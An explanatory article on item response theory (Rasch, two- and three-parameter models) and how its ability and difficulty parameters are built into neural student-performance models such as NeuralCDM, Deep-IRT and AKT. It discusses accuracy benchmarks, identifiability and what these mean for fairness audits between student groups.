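# Item response theory as a basis for fair machine-learning models of student performance

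## What does item response theory say about a student and a question?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that calculate the probability that a given student answers a given question correctly. Each model uses one number to describe the student and one to three numbers to describe the question. The ideas go back to the 1930s and 1940s. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the simplest of the models still in use, and in 1968 Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out the general framework (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Item Response Theory*, 2021). Many large testing programmes now build and score their tests with these models (Livingston, *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, 2020).

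Researchers who use machine learning to predict students' answers often build item response theory's student and question parameters into a neural network. If the predictions are lower for boys than for girls, or for poor pupils than for rich ones, how far researchers can use these parameters to identify the cause depends on what the parameters mean.

An *item* is one test question or exercise with a recorded answer, here always right or wrong. *Latent ability*, written θ (theta), is the unobserved skill level that the model infers from a student's answers. The term does not imply inborn talent. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, points out that a student's ability is fixed only in a given context, and that remedial teaching between two tests would change it. An item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly, guessing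 aside, so ability and difficulty are on the same scale and can be compared directly. An item's *discrimination*, a, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

### From ability to a predicted answer

In the Rasch model only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Under the Rasch model, a student of ability 0.5 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, of correctly answering an item of difficulty −0.5, because ability exceeds difficulty by 1. For an item of difficulty 1.5, the gap is −1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^1), or 0.27. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, about 2.7, whatever the item. Plotted against ability, the probability forms an S-shaped curve, and a change in difficulty moves the curve left or right without altering its shape. Rasch curves for items of different difficulty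 never cross, so an item that is harder than another for one student is harder for every student.

The two-parameter model drops that restriction by letting items differ in discrimination:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, a student whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 0.88 probability of answering correctly, and a student one unit below has a probability of 0.12. With a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. With a = 0, every student has a probability of one half, so the item gives no information about any student. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, write the exponent as aθ + d, which is the same model with d = −ab.

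Multiple-choice questions need a further parameter, because a student who knows nothing still gets some of them right. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Blind guessing among four options would suggest a c of 0.25. With that value, the chance that the student of ability 0.5 answers the hard item correctly rises from 0.27 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or 0.45. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 0.625 rather than 0.5, which is why the definition of difficulty leaves out guessing.

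### From answers back to ability

In practice, a student's ability is unknown and has to be estimated from their answers. Suppose the difficulties of three Rasch items are known from earlier data to be −1, 0 and 1, and a student gets the first two right and the last one wrong. For any given ability, the probability of this pattern is the chance of getting the first item right, times the chance of getting the second right, times the chance of getting the third wrong. A student of ability 0 would produce the pattern with probability 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.27. For ability 2 the product is 0.23, and for ability −1 it is 0.12. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability that makes this product largest.

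Under the Rasch model, the product peaks at the ability where the expected number of right answers, the sum of the three probabilities, equals the number the student actually got right, here two. A standard way to find that ability is to start from a guess, subtract the expected number of right answers from the actual number, divide the difference by the sum of P(1 − P) over the items, and add the result to the guess.

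| Trial ability | Chance on item −1 | Chance on item 0 | Chance on item 1 | Expected number right | Sum of P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.500 | 0.643 |
| 0.777 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.985 | 0.586 |
| 0.803 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 2.000 | 0.583 |

The shortfall at ability 0 is 0.5, and dividing it by 0.643 gives a new guess of 0.777. One more step gives 0.803, and further steps don't change it, so the estimated ability is about 0.80.

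The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the last column's sum, 1/√0.583, or about 1.3. With only three answers, the 95 per cent interval around 0.80 runs from roughly −1.8 to 3.4, which covers almost everyone in a typical population. A Rasch test needs at least 45 items to bring the standard error down to 0.3, because each item adds P(1 − P) to the sum, and this is at most 0.25, its value when ability equals difficulty. Questions far too easy or too hard for a student add little information, and highly discriminating questions near the student's level add the most.

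The Rasch estimate depends only on how many of the three answers were right, so a student who got the middle item wrong and the hardest one right would also receive 0.80. When items differ in discrimination, the estimate also depends on which answers were right. Baker works through the pattern right, wrong, right on items of the same difficulties with discriminations of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and estimates an ability of 0.33 with a standard error of 1.23. On the same items, the pattern right, right, wrong gives about 0.99. Both patterns have two right answers, but the second estimate is higher because those answers are on the more discriminating items.

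Maximum likelihood gives an estimate of plus or minus infinity for a student who gets everything right or everything wrong. The usual fix is to combine the answers with a prior, an assumed distribution of ability in the population. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability after three right answers is 0.93. The prior also pulls other students' estimates toward the assumed average, especially when the evidence is weak. The estimate for the student with two right answers drops from 0.80 to about 0.30. Anyone who compares such estimates between groups should know which average was assumed.

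Measurement error matters even when nobody reports it. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) consider a researcher who wants to estimate the effect of college on earnings and must adjust for motivation, which can only be measured by questionnaire. They show that adjusting for an estimate of motivation, including one from the two-parameter model, leaves some of the confounding in place and biases the result. An auditor who compares students "of equal ability" has a similar problem, because the auditor can match students only on estimates of their ability.

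### What has to hold

These calculations rest on assumptions, and Perrett and Kanopka name three for the two-parameter model. *Unidimensionality* means that the chance of a right answer depends entirely, or almost entirely, on one latent trait. *Monotonicity* means that this chance always rises with ability. *Local independence* means that once a student's ability is known, their answer to one item gives no information about their answer to another. Local independence justifies multiplying the three probabilities above.

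Two questions about the same reading passage can violate local independence, since a student who misreads the passage is likely to miss both. The testers behind PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, look for such cases in a field trial. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)* describes merging questions when success on one seems to depend on success on an earlier one. Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the previous answers, also strictly violate local independence, although Chen and colleagues cite theory under which the ability estimate remains sound.

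A single ability dimension is often a good approximation, but it is never exactly right. PISA reports a single mathematics scale alongside subscales for parts of the subject. The subscales correlate highly across students, which supports the single scale, but the OECD notes that differences between them often appear at group level, for instance between boys and girls. A single ability can therefore describe most students well and still hide how groups differ across parts of the subject. When one ability is not enough, multidimensional models give each student several and use a *Q-matrix*, a table of the knowledge concepts each question requires, to determine which abilities count towards each question.

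According to Chen and colleagues, statistical tests on a reasonably large sample will typically find some misfit between real data and these conditions. The practical question is whether the misfit is large enough to interfere with the model's intended use.

### A scale with no natural zero

Add 10 to every student's ability and to every item's difficulty, and each gap, hence each predicted probability, stays exactly as it was. In the two-parameter model one can also double all abilities and difficulties and halve all discriminations, again with no effect on any prediction. The answers therefore cannot settle where zero lies or how long a unit is. Somebody has to choose. (The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to one, which leaves only the zero.)

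Ability scales commonly have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the sample used to estimate the item parameters. When PISA first reported each subject, it instead set the average across OECD countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. Difficulty is also partly a matter of convention. When PISA describes what students at a given level have mastered, it often places a task at the point where a student has a 62 per cent chance of answering correctly, rather than 50 per cent.

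Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, points out that a θ of zero places a student at the average of a reference group but does not show what that student can do. The scale's zero and unit are not its only arbitrary features. If the response curves may change shape, any transformation that preserves the order of students fits the data equally well, so we cannot tell from the answers whether the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Choi studies a scale on which 0 stands for ignorance of a defined set of tasks and 1 for mastery of it, but students' positions on this scale proved hard to estimate. In a reanalysis of law school admission test data, examinees with perfect scores were placed at 67, 75 or 100 per cent of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

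The meaning of a percentage score depends on the questions. A student of ability 0.5 can expect 73 per cent on a test whose items have difficulty −0.5 and 27 per cent on one whose items have difficulty 1.5. Both tests would on average give the same ability estimate, within sampling error, provided that all the items measure the same trait and their parameters lie on a common scale. PISA relies on this to report results on one scale when students answer different questions, and it uses overlapping test forms to secure the common scale. The ability estimate still depends on the population used to define the scale's zero.

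Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, show why it is useful to separate student ability from question difficulty. They gave end-of-term exams to 1,686 students in 91 American college classes. A language model wrote the questions for 71 classes, and the questions for the other 20, all statistics classes, came from a standardized exam. Students answered about 60 per cent of the AI-written questions correctly and 39 per cent of the standardized ones. From these percentages alone, we can't tell whether the AI-written questions were easier or the students who took them were stronger. But all the students had also taken the same pre-test. Its questions served as *anchor items*, which are assumed to work alike in all groups and are used to place the groups on one ability scale. Under the two-parameter model, the estimated average difficulty was −0.45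 for the AI-written questions and 0.35 for the standardized ones, and the average discriminations were 1.3 and 1.2. With these averages, a student of ability 0 would have a 0.64 chance of answering an AI-written question correctly and a 0.40 chance for a standardized one, close to the observed percentages.

The result depends on how the researchers modeled ability. They set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, as the model requires, and treated each student's ability as constant throughout the semester. If students in one set of classes learned more than those in the other, part of their learning would appear in the model as easier questions.

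### Three things that can differ between groups

Suppose a model gives girls on average a 73 per cent chance of answering an item correctly and boys 50 per cent. We can check these *predicted answers* against the students' actual answers, but we cannot observe the *ability estimates* and *item parameters* used to compute them. The same two percentages arise if the girls have an ability of 0.5 and the boys −0.5, on an item of difficulty −0.5 for everyone. They also arise if both groups have an ability of 0.5 and the item has difficulty −0.5 for girls and 0.5 for boys, in which case the question itself favours girls. Students' answers alone are not always enough to tell which explanation is right, as *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) demonstrates with five Rasch items.

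If two groups have equal ability and each exercise behaves the same way for both, the model should still predict lower success for the group that receives harder exercises.

Chen and colleagues compare psychometrics with collaborative filtering, the method a film service uses to predict what a subscriber will like. The models look similar, but a film service needs only the predicted values for each user and film, and can use any hidden numbers that produce them, whereas a psychometrician wants the hidden numbers themselves. A program that predicts students' answers accurately therefore meets the film service's standard, but showing that its "ability" and "difficulty" numbers measure what their names suggest requires a different kind of evidence.

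## How are ability and difficulty built into a neural network?

A neural network can predict students' answers without any parameter for ability or difficulty. With enough answer records, it learns hidden numbers that predict well, but no single one of them represents, say, a student's command of fractions. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to combine the psychometric parameters with a neural network. NeuralCDM uses the parameters at the start of the calculation, while Deep-IRT and Wide and Deep IRT use them at the end. Attentive knowledge tracing (AKT) keeps only a difficulty parameter, as part of the numerical code for each question.

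A neural network is a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In NeuralCDM that curve is the S-shaped function from the Rasch model, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), written σ(x). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit the recorded answers. The Rasch model is a network with a single unit, whose input is ability minus difficulty.

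### A gap for every concept

Cognitive diagnosis means estimating a student's proficiency on each of several knowledge concepts from their answers. *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced NeuralCDM, a model for this task that much later work extends. It gives each student a proficiency vector with one number between 0 and 1 for each concept, so a student with [0.9, 0.2] is strong on the first concept and weak on the second. Each item has a difficulty for each concept and a single discrimination, all between 0 and 1. It also has a row in the Q-matrix, with a 1 for every concept the item requires and a 0 elsewhere. Experts usually supply the Q-matrix, and training estimates the proficiencies, difficulties and discriminations.

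The first layer computes, for each concept,

input = Q × (proficiency − difficulty) × discrimination

If an item requires one concept and has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.8, the input for a student whose proficiency on that concept is 0.7 is 1 × (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.16. For a concept that the item does not require, the Q-matrix entry is 0 instead of 1, so the input is 0 whatever the student's proficiency.

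In the full model, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units and one output unit turn these inputs into a probability. A miniature version with invented weights shows the steps. Suppose that there is one hidden unit with weight 6 and bias −0.5, and an output unit with weight 4 and bias −2. The hidden unit gives σ(6 × 0.16 − 0.5) = σ(0.46) = 0.613. The output unit gives σ(4 × 0.613 − 2) = σ(0.452) = 0.61, which is the predicted chance of a right answer. Here are the results for four students on the same item, beside those of the two-parameter model with the same numbers:

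| Proficiency | Input | Miniature network | Two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Training compares p, the predicted probability of a right answer, with the actual answer through the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. If p = 0.61, the loss is 0.49 for a right answer and 0.94 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. After a right answer, it raises the student's estimated proficiency on the required concept and lowers the item's estimated difficulty, and after a wrong answer it does the reverse.

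Both weights in the miniature network are positive, and Wang and colleagues require every weight in the full network to be positive too. Higher proficiency therefore raises the input, each hidden unit and the output in turn, so a more proficient student never gets a lower predicted chance of answering correctly. This is the monotonicity assumption of item response theory. Without the restriction, training could produce a negative weight, and a high "proficiency" could then predict failure. To test the effect of the restriction, they checked, for pairs of students, whether the one with the higher proficiency on a concept also did better on the items that require it. Agreement was much lower when they allowed negative weights, and also when they learned the concepts for each item in training instead of taking them from the Q-matrix. They acknowledge that positive weights may limit what the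 network can fit.

The classical models are special cases of NeuralCDM once its limits on parameter values are removed. With one concept, a Q-matrix entry of 1 and no hidden layers, the input passes straight through σ and the prediction becomes σ(discrimination × (proficiency − difficulty)), which is the two-parameter model. Fixing the discrimination at 1 gives the Rasch model. Adding up the gaps between proficiency and difficulty over several concepts before applying σ gives a multidimensional item response model. The limits must be removed because NeuralCDM keeps proficiency, difficulty and discrimination between 0 and 1, so the input lies between −1 and 1 and σ alone could only produce predictions between 0.27 and 0.73. NeuralCDM relies on its later layers to widen this range, whereas the classical models let ability and difficulty take any real value.

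By adding those later layers, the network can learn the shape of the response curve and how several concepts combine. But difficulty is no longer the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly. In the miniature network, a student whose proficiency equals the difficulty has a chance of 0.38, and other weights would give a different figure. A difficulty of 0.5 in NeuralCDM therefore has no fixed meaning apart from the rest of the network.

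Because an item affects only the proficiencies marked in its Q-matrix row, a student who has never answered an item on percentages keeps the starting value for percentages, which NeuralCDM draws at random. KaNCD, a later extension, addresses such gaps by modelling associations between concepts, so practice on fractions can shift the estimate for percentages. According to *TLCD* (2025), KaNCD learns its representations of students and concepts during training. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) describes KaNCD as more complex and heavily reliant on high-quality data. Wang and colleagues had themselves tried to repair the Q-matrix by predicting missing concepts from the text of each exercise. An equation with a division sign, for instance, probably requires division even if the expert labelled it only "equation".

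NeuralCDM identifies a student only by a number, so it doesn't use gender, income or ethnicity, but adding them is easy. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes extensions that compute a student's proficiency partly from age, gender, region, school and parents' occupation. Two students with identical answers can then receive different proficiencies because their parents do different jobs. The effect resembles that of a prior, which pulls uncertain estimates toward an assumed average, except that here the average depends on the student's background.

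The basic design is still in use. Wang, Zheng and Zeng (2025), in *A Closed-Loop Personalized Learning Agent Integrating Neural Cognitive Diagnosis, Bounded-Ability Adaptive Testing*, feed its proficiency estimates to a language model that writes study advice. The advice for one student, with estimates of 0.18 for simple probability and 0.13 for the mean, was to start again from the basic concepts. The method in *Ability-Residual Decoupled Modeling for Affective Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) can be added to NeuralCDM, to one-dimensional or multidimensional item response models, or to DINA. DINA is an older model that treats each concept as either mastered or not. A student must have mastered all the required concepts to answer correctly, apart from slips and lucky guesses.

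### The Rasch formula as the last step

NeuralCDM treats proficiency as constant over the period that the data cover. This suits an examination better than a term of practice, in which students learn. Knowledge tracing predicts a student's next answer from the sequence of earlier ones. Deep knowledge tracing, which brought neural networks to this task in 2015, stores its information about a student in one vector and updates it after each answer. The model predicts well, but its vector cannot be interpreted as a measure of ability. Yeung (2019), in *Deep-IRT*, added a Rasch-like formula to the end of a sequence network to obtain interpretable numbers.

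Deep-IRT starts from an existing design, the dynamic key-value memory network. Its memory has two parts, a fixed set of vectors for hidden concepts and a changing set of vectors for the student's state on each of them. For each new question, the network

1. compares the question's vector with the concept vectors and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1;
2. averages the student's state vectors using those weights, and combines the result with the question's vector;
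3. passes the combination through one layer to get an ability, and passes the question alone through another layer to get a difficulty, each between −1 and 1;
4. predicts the chance of a right answer as σ(3 × ability − difficulty);
5. updates the student's state once the answer is in, by erasing part of the old state and adding new information.

With ability 0.4 and difficulty 0.6, the prediction is σ(3 × 0.4 − 0.6) = σ(0.6) = 0.65. Yeung multiplies ability by 3 because otherwise no prediction could exceed σ(2) = 0.88. This also puts ability and difficulty on different scales, so a student has an even chance of answering correctly when ability is a third of the difficulty, here 0.2.

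This design keeps the output formula, so higher ability still means a higher predicted chance of a correct answer. However, it only partly separates the student from the question. The layer that computes ability receives the question's vector as well as the student's state, so the same student has a different ability for each question at each moment. In item response theory, one ability has to account for all of a student's answers, which lets us compare students who answered different items.

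Yeung compared difficulty estimates for 131 questions from a Hong Kong mathematics app with other measures. The one-parameter item response model's estimates correlated 0.96 with the share of students who got each question wrong at the first attempt, and Deep-IRT's correlated 0.56. The correlations with the publisher's labels of easy, medium and hard were 0.39 for the one-parameter model and 0.08 for Deep-IRT. Part of the gap may arise because Deep-IRT used every attempt and the one-parameter model used only the first. Some of Deep-IRT's ability estimates also moved the wrong way. One student's estimated ability in multi-step equations rose after a wrong answer to a multi-step equation. Deep-IRT takes as input only the question and whether the answer was correct, so student background cannot enter directly.

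Pu, Yan and Zhang, in *Predicting Students’ Future Success*, also finish with the Rasch formula, but they compute ability from behaviour. Their Wide and Deep IRT predicts answers on an end-of-unit test from the homework that came before it. The data come from EDM Cup 2023, a prediction contest that used records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. For each homework question, a small network receives

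- the sequence of actions the student took, such as a wrong response, then a request for the answer, then a correct response;
- the share of students who got the question right at the first attempt without help;
- how many assignments ago the question came up;
- whether the student skipped the question;
- a numerical summary of the question's text.

The network outputs one number per homework question, and the student's ability is the average of these numbers. If three questions give 1.2, 0.3 and −0.6, the ability is 0.3. For a test item of difficulty −0.5, ability exceeds difficulty by 0.8, and the Rasch formula gives a 0.69 probability of a correct answer. Multiple-choice items also get a guessing parameter.

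Wide and Deep IRT keeps the Rasch model's single ability per student (one for each course unit) and fixed difficulty per test item. It has no separate parameter for each student, so it needs only about 5,200 parameters, compared with roughly 70,000 to 77,000 for the Rasch model that Pu and colleagues fitted to the same data. It can also estimate the ability of a student who was not in the training data.

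The meaning of ability changes, however, because two students with the same right and wrong answers can now differ in ability if one of them clicked for help sooner. When students in the lowest fifth by estimated ability asked for the answer before trying a question, 22 per cent of their requests came within three seconds, compared with 7 per cent in the highest fifth. Pu and colleagues suspect that some were gaming the system, but they also found that these students asked for answers less often on easy questions, which suggests that many were stuck. Students left 23 per cent of assigned homework questions unanswered. If poorer students skip more homework because they have less time or a worse internet connection, the model may treat this as a difference in ability, even though income is not an input. Adding income would be awkward, because the framework offers no clear way to include facts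 about a student, such as an earlier course grade.

### A difficulty inside the question's code

Most knowledge tracing models before 2020 treated all questions on the same concept as one question because data were scarce. In the 2009 ASSISTments data, 4,151 students answered 16,891 questions on 110 concepts, and many questions had only a few answers. *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing* (Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan, 2020) used the idea behind the Rasch model to tell the questions apart without adding many parameters.

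A network represents each question as an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. In AKT,

question vector = concept vector + difficulty × variation vector

All questions on a concept share the concept vector and the variation vector, and each question has its own difficulty, a single number. If the concept vector is (1.0, 0.2) and the variation vector is (0.5, −0.4), a question of difficulty 0 has the vector (1.0, 0.2), one of difficulty 1 has (1.5, −0.2) and one of difficulty −1 has (0.5, 0.6). The three points lie on a straight line, in order of difficulty. AKT represents each past answer in the same way, with different concept and variation vectors for right and wrong answers.

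With 256 numbers per vector, a separate embedding for each question in the 2009 data would take 16,891 × 256, or about 4.3 million parameters. The shared vectors and one difficulty per question take 2 × 110 × 256 + 16,891, or about 73,000 parameters.

The rest of AKT is an attention network, which forms weighted averages of past records. Two encoders first adjust each question and answer vector based on the earlier ones. A third part then compares the current question with each earlier one and gives more weight to answers on similar questions. The weight also decays exponentially with an answer's age, but practice on unrelated concepts adds little to that age. An answer on prime numbers from nine steps ago can therefore still count toward a new question on prime numbers if the student worked on Venn diagrams in between. Finally, a fully connected network combines the weighted average with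 the question vector and outputs the probability of a correct answer.

Less of item response theory survives here than in the other designs. AKT has no ability parameter, only the summary vector, and it never subtracts difficulty from anything. Ghosh and colleagues call their attention mechanism monotonic, but this refers to the fading of old answers. Nothing in AKT forces the predicted chance to fall as difficulty rises. Even the sign of the difficulties is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every difficulty on a concept, together with its variation vectors, leaves every prediction unchanged. (Whether the data pin the parameters down is an open question for the other designs too.)

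The difficulties seem to track how hard the questions are. When Ghosh and colleagues plotted the question vectors from the 2009 data, the questions on most concepts formed a curve with easy ones at one end and hard ones at the other. On ordering decimals, picking the largest of 6.7, 6.4, 3.4 and 5.1 had a difficulty of −0.040, and a task that mixed fractions, decimals and negative numbers had a difficulty of 0.028.

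AKT's inputs are the question, its concept and whether the student answered correctly, so it does not use student background. Its designers measured how the Rasch embeddings affect accuracy, and later audits have looked at how they affect the gaps between groups.

### How much accuracy does the network buy?

Most comparisons use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparisons below test neural models and plain item response theory on the same data. Wang and colleagues used mathematics examinations from Chinese high schools and the ASSISTments data for 2009. Pu and colleagues used the EDM Cup, whose organisers split the test data into a public and a private half.

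| Test data | Best one-ability item response model | Multidimensional item response model | Neural model | Wide and Deep IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese examinations | 0.795 | 0.813 | 0.820 (NeuralCDM) | – |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.749 (NeuralCDM) | – |
| EDM Cup, public half | 0.772 (three-parameter) | – | 0.777 (AKT) | 0.791 |
| EDM Cup, private half | 0.773 (two-parameter) | – | 0.762 (AKT) | 0.786 |

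NeuralCDM beat the one-ability model on both datasets, but a multidimensional item response model without hidden layers achieved much of the same gain. It gained 0.018 of the 0.025 difference on the examinations and about half of the 0.064 difference on ASSISTments. On the examination data, improving the Q-matrix with concepts from the exercise text raised NeuralCDM from 0.820 to 0.835, a gain twice as large as its lead over the multidimensional model. Wang and colleagues tested on held-out answers from students whose other answers were in the training data, so we learn little from these figures about new students.

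In the EDM Cup data, the classical models were competitive with AKT, which has about 3.5 million parameters, and all three, even the Rasch model, beat it on the private half. On each half, only six of the 49 competing teams did better than the two-parameter model. Deep knowledge tracing, which works with skills rather than questions, reached AUCs of only 0.701 and 0.667. Pu and colleagues think it did badly because it cannot estimate how hard each test question is. Their own model's lead came from the clickstream. Without the action sequences, its AUC fell to 0.737 and 0.744, below the plain Rasch model's 0.763 and 0.765.

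Item difficulty also explains much of AKT's advantage over other networks. On ASSISTments 2017, the Rasch embeddings raised AKT from 0.728 to 0.770, and similar embeddings raised deep knowledge tracing from 0.726 to 0.754. On the 2009 data, AKT gained less, from 0.817 to 0.835, and deep knowledge tracing barely improved. Ghosh and colleagues did not include a plain item response model, with one difficulty per question and one ability per student, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have done as well.

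The 2009 figures were also too high for every model. If a question covers two concepts, the dataset as usually prepared records the answer twice, so a sequence model can use the first record to predict the second. When Ghosh and colleagues merged these records, AKT's figure fell from 0.835 to 0.787 and deep knowledge tracing's fell from 0.817 to 0.762.

Weak baselines have also exaggerated the networks' advantage. Yeung compared Deep-IRT with performance factors analysis, a relative of the Rasch model that replaces ability with a weighted count of a student's earlier successes and failures on the skill. On ASSISTments 2009, performance factors analysis scored 0.597 and Deep-IRT scored 0.817. In a 2026 run on another copy of the dataset, a performance factors model scored 0.698.

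In *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, Saputra (2026) set out to give simple and neural models the same information. Performance factors analysis, the simple model, counts only past answers on the skill in question. A recurrent network updates a hidden state after each answer, so it uses answers on all skills and their order. On the 2009 data, the network scored 0.747, and adding counts from other skills raised the simple model from 0.698 to 0.714. Saputra also found that this copy of the data differed from the corrected official release in the answer sequences of 817 of 4,148 students. On the corrected release, the network still led the improved simple model, by 0.732 to 0.695.

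The next test used a fresh sample of 4,000 students from ASSISTments 2015 and limited every model to the same 20 previous answers. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

| Model (ASSISTments 2015, last 20 answers) | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic model with counts | 0.1767 |
| Recurrent network | 0.1751 |
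| Logistic model with order | 0.1739 |

The network performed better than the count model but slightly worse than a logistic model that also takes the order of answers into account. The difference of 0.00125 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.00008 to 0.00243, which only just excludes zero, and it comes from 582 test students on one platform. This does not show that logistic models are better in general, but on this dataset the network's advantage disappeared once a logistic model had the same history.

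Part of the advantage on the 2009 data arises early in a student's record. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) revisits a 2021 finding that deep models outperformed classical ones partly because they made better initial predictions. Saputra's results fit this finding. On a student's first question about a skill, the recurrent network scored 0.722 and performance factors analysis scored 0.650. On later questions, they scored 0.755 and 0.707. At the first question, the classical model has no successes or failures to count, while the network can use the student's work on other skills. An item response model with one general ability also uses that work.

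Newer networks have not settled the matter, partly because their ranking shifts with the dataset. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, ran many neural models on three datasets with the same five-fold procedure. These are the AUCs for the two models described above and for deep knowledge tracing:

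| Dataset | Deep knowledge tracing | Deep-IRT | AKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS Task 3/4 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.809 | 0.795 | 0.828 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.726 |

Deep-IRT scores 0.006 to 0.014 below deep knowledge tracing, so making its output readable seems to slightly reduce accuracy, although Yeung had found no loss. AKT leads clearly on two datasets but has no lead on ASSISTments 2015, where Ghosh and colleagues had reported one of 0.05 in 2020. The ranking covers only neural models, but Jiang and colleagues measured what a network adds to a simpler statistical predictor that uses the history of questions and answers. On NIPS Task 3/4, the network raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on the answers for which the simpler predictor's predictions were most certain. It raised accuracy by 8.9 points on those for which they were least certain, which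 made up about three quarters of the data.

Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, concluded that deep knowledge tracing tends to model a student's general ability instead of following each skill through time. An untrained recurrent network predicted about as well as the trained one. That would help explain why item response models, which start from a single ability, have remained so close to the networks in accuracy.

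## Can the network's ability estimates be trusted as measurements?

A high AUC shows only that a model's proficiencies, difficulties and weights predict well together, and many other combinations may predict equally well. Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2022), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, list predictive performance and the recovery of hidden parameters as separate qualities of a model. Researchers can test predictive performance on real data, but to test parameter recovery they often have to simulate students whose abilities they set themselves.

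An auditor needs sound parameters as well as good predictions, because claiming that one group is less proficient than another, or comparing boys and girls "of equal proficiency", means using the network's ability estimates as measurements.

Some researchers accept worse predictions in return for parameters they can interpret. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) introduces a knowledge tracing model that predicts less accurately than deep knowledge tracing on all three datasets tested. On two of them it is also less accurate than Bayesian knowledge tracing, a 1990s model that treats each skill as either learned or not. The main argument for the new model is a proof of the conditions under which the data determine its parameters uniquely. The parameters can be recovered exactly when researchers design the sequence of practice, but recovery fails on ordinary observational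 records.

### One set of predictions, many sets of proficiencies

A parameter is *identifiable* if two different values of it always imply different patterns of answers. The proficiencies in NeuralCDM are not identifiable in this sense, for much the same reason that an item response scale has no natural zero or unit. The first layer uses only the gap between proficiency and difficulty. Adding 0.1 to every student's proficiency in fractions, and to the fractions difficulty of every item, therefore changes no prediction. One can also halve all these numbers and double the first-layer weights that multiply them. Here is the miniature network from the previous section, whose item has a discrimination of 0.8, before and after halving:

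| | Original | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Girl's proficiency | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Boy's proficiency | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Item difficulty | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the hidden unit | 6 | 12 |
| Girl's predicted chance | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Boy's predicted chance | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Gap in proficiency | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The second version also satisfies NeuralCDM's restrictions, because its weights are still positive and its proficiencies are still between 0 and 1. One report could therefore show girls leading by 0.2 in fractions and another by 0.1, even though both describe the same students with the same answers and predictions.

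Within one concept, both changes preserve the order of the students. They may change an overall ranking, because each concept has its own arbitrary unit. Suppose one student has 0.8 in fractions and 0.3 in geometry, and another has 0.5 in both. The first student has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.50. If we halve the fractions scale, the averages become 0.35 and 0.375, and the second student leads. For the same reason, we can't compare raw gaps across concepts, for example to find out whether boys trail further in fractions than in geometry.

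An auditor can partly solve the problem by dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all students' proficiencies in that concept. Shifting or rescaling the proficiencies doesn't change this ratio, but noise in the estimates does, because it increases the standard deviation.

Raw proficiencies can also mislead because they may occupy a narrow range. In *ReliCD*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained NeuralCDM on the 2009 ASSISTments data and found nearly all proficiencies between 0.4 and 0.6, whether or not the student had practised the concept. A gap of 0.05 would be a quarter of that range, though it looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 1.

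In practice, the model ends up with one of the equivalent solutions, and which one may depend on the random starting values, when training stops, or a prior. *StanBKT* (2026), which presents a software package for Bayesian knowledge tracing, recommends priors partly because they ease identifiability problems. Priors determine which solution the software returns, but the scale then comes from the analyst's assumptions rather than the students' answers.

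### Same answers, different diagnoses

NeuralCDM learns each student's proficiencies as a free vector, starting from random values. *Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of students who had identical answer records in a set of Chinese high school examinations. NeuralCDM had given the two students different proficiencies in more than half of the pairs.

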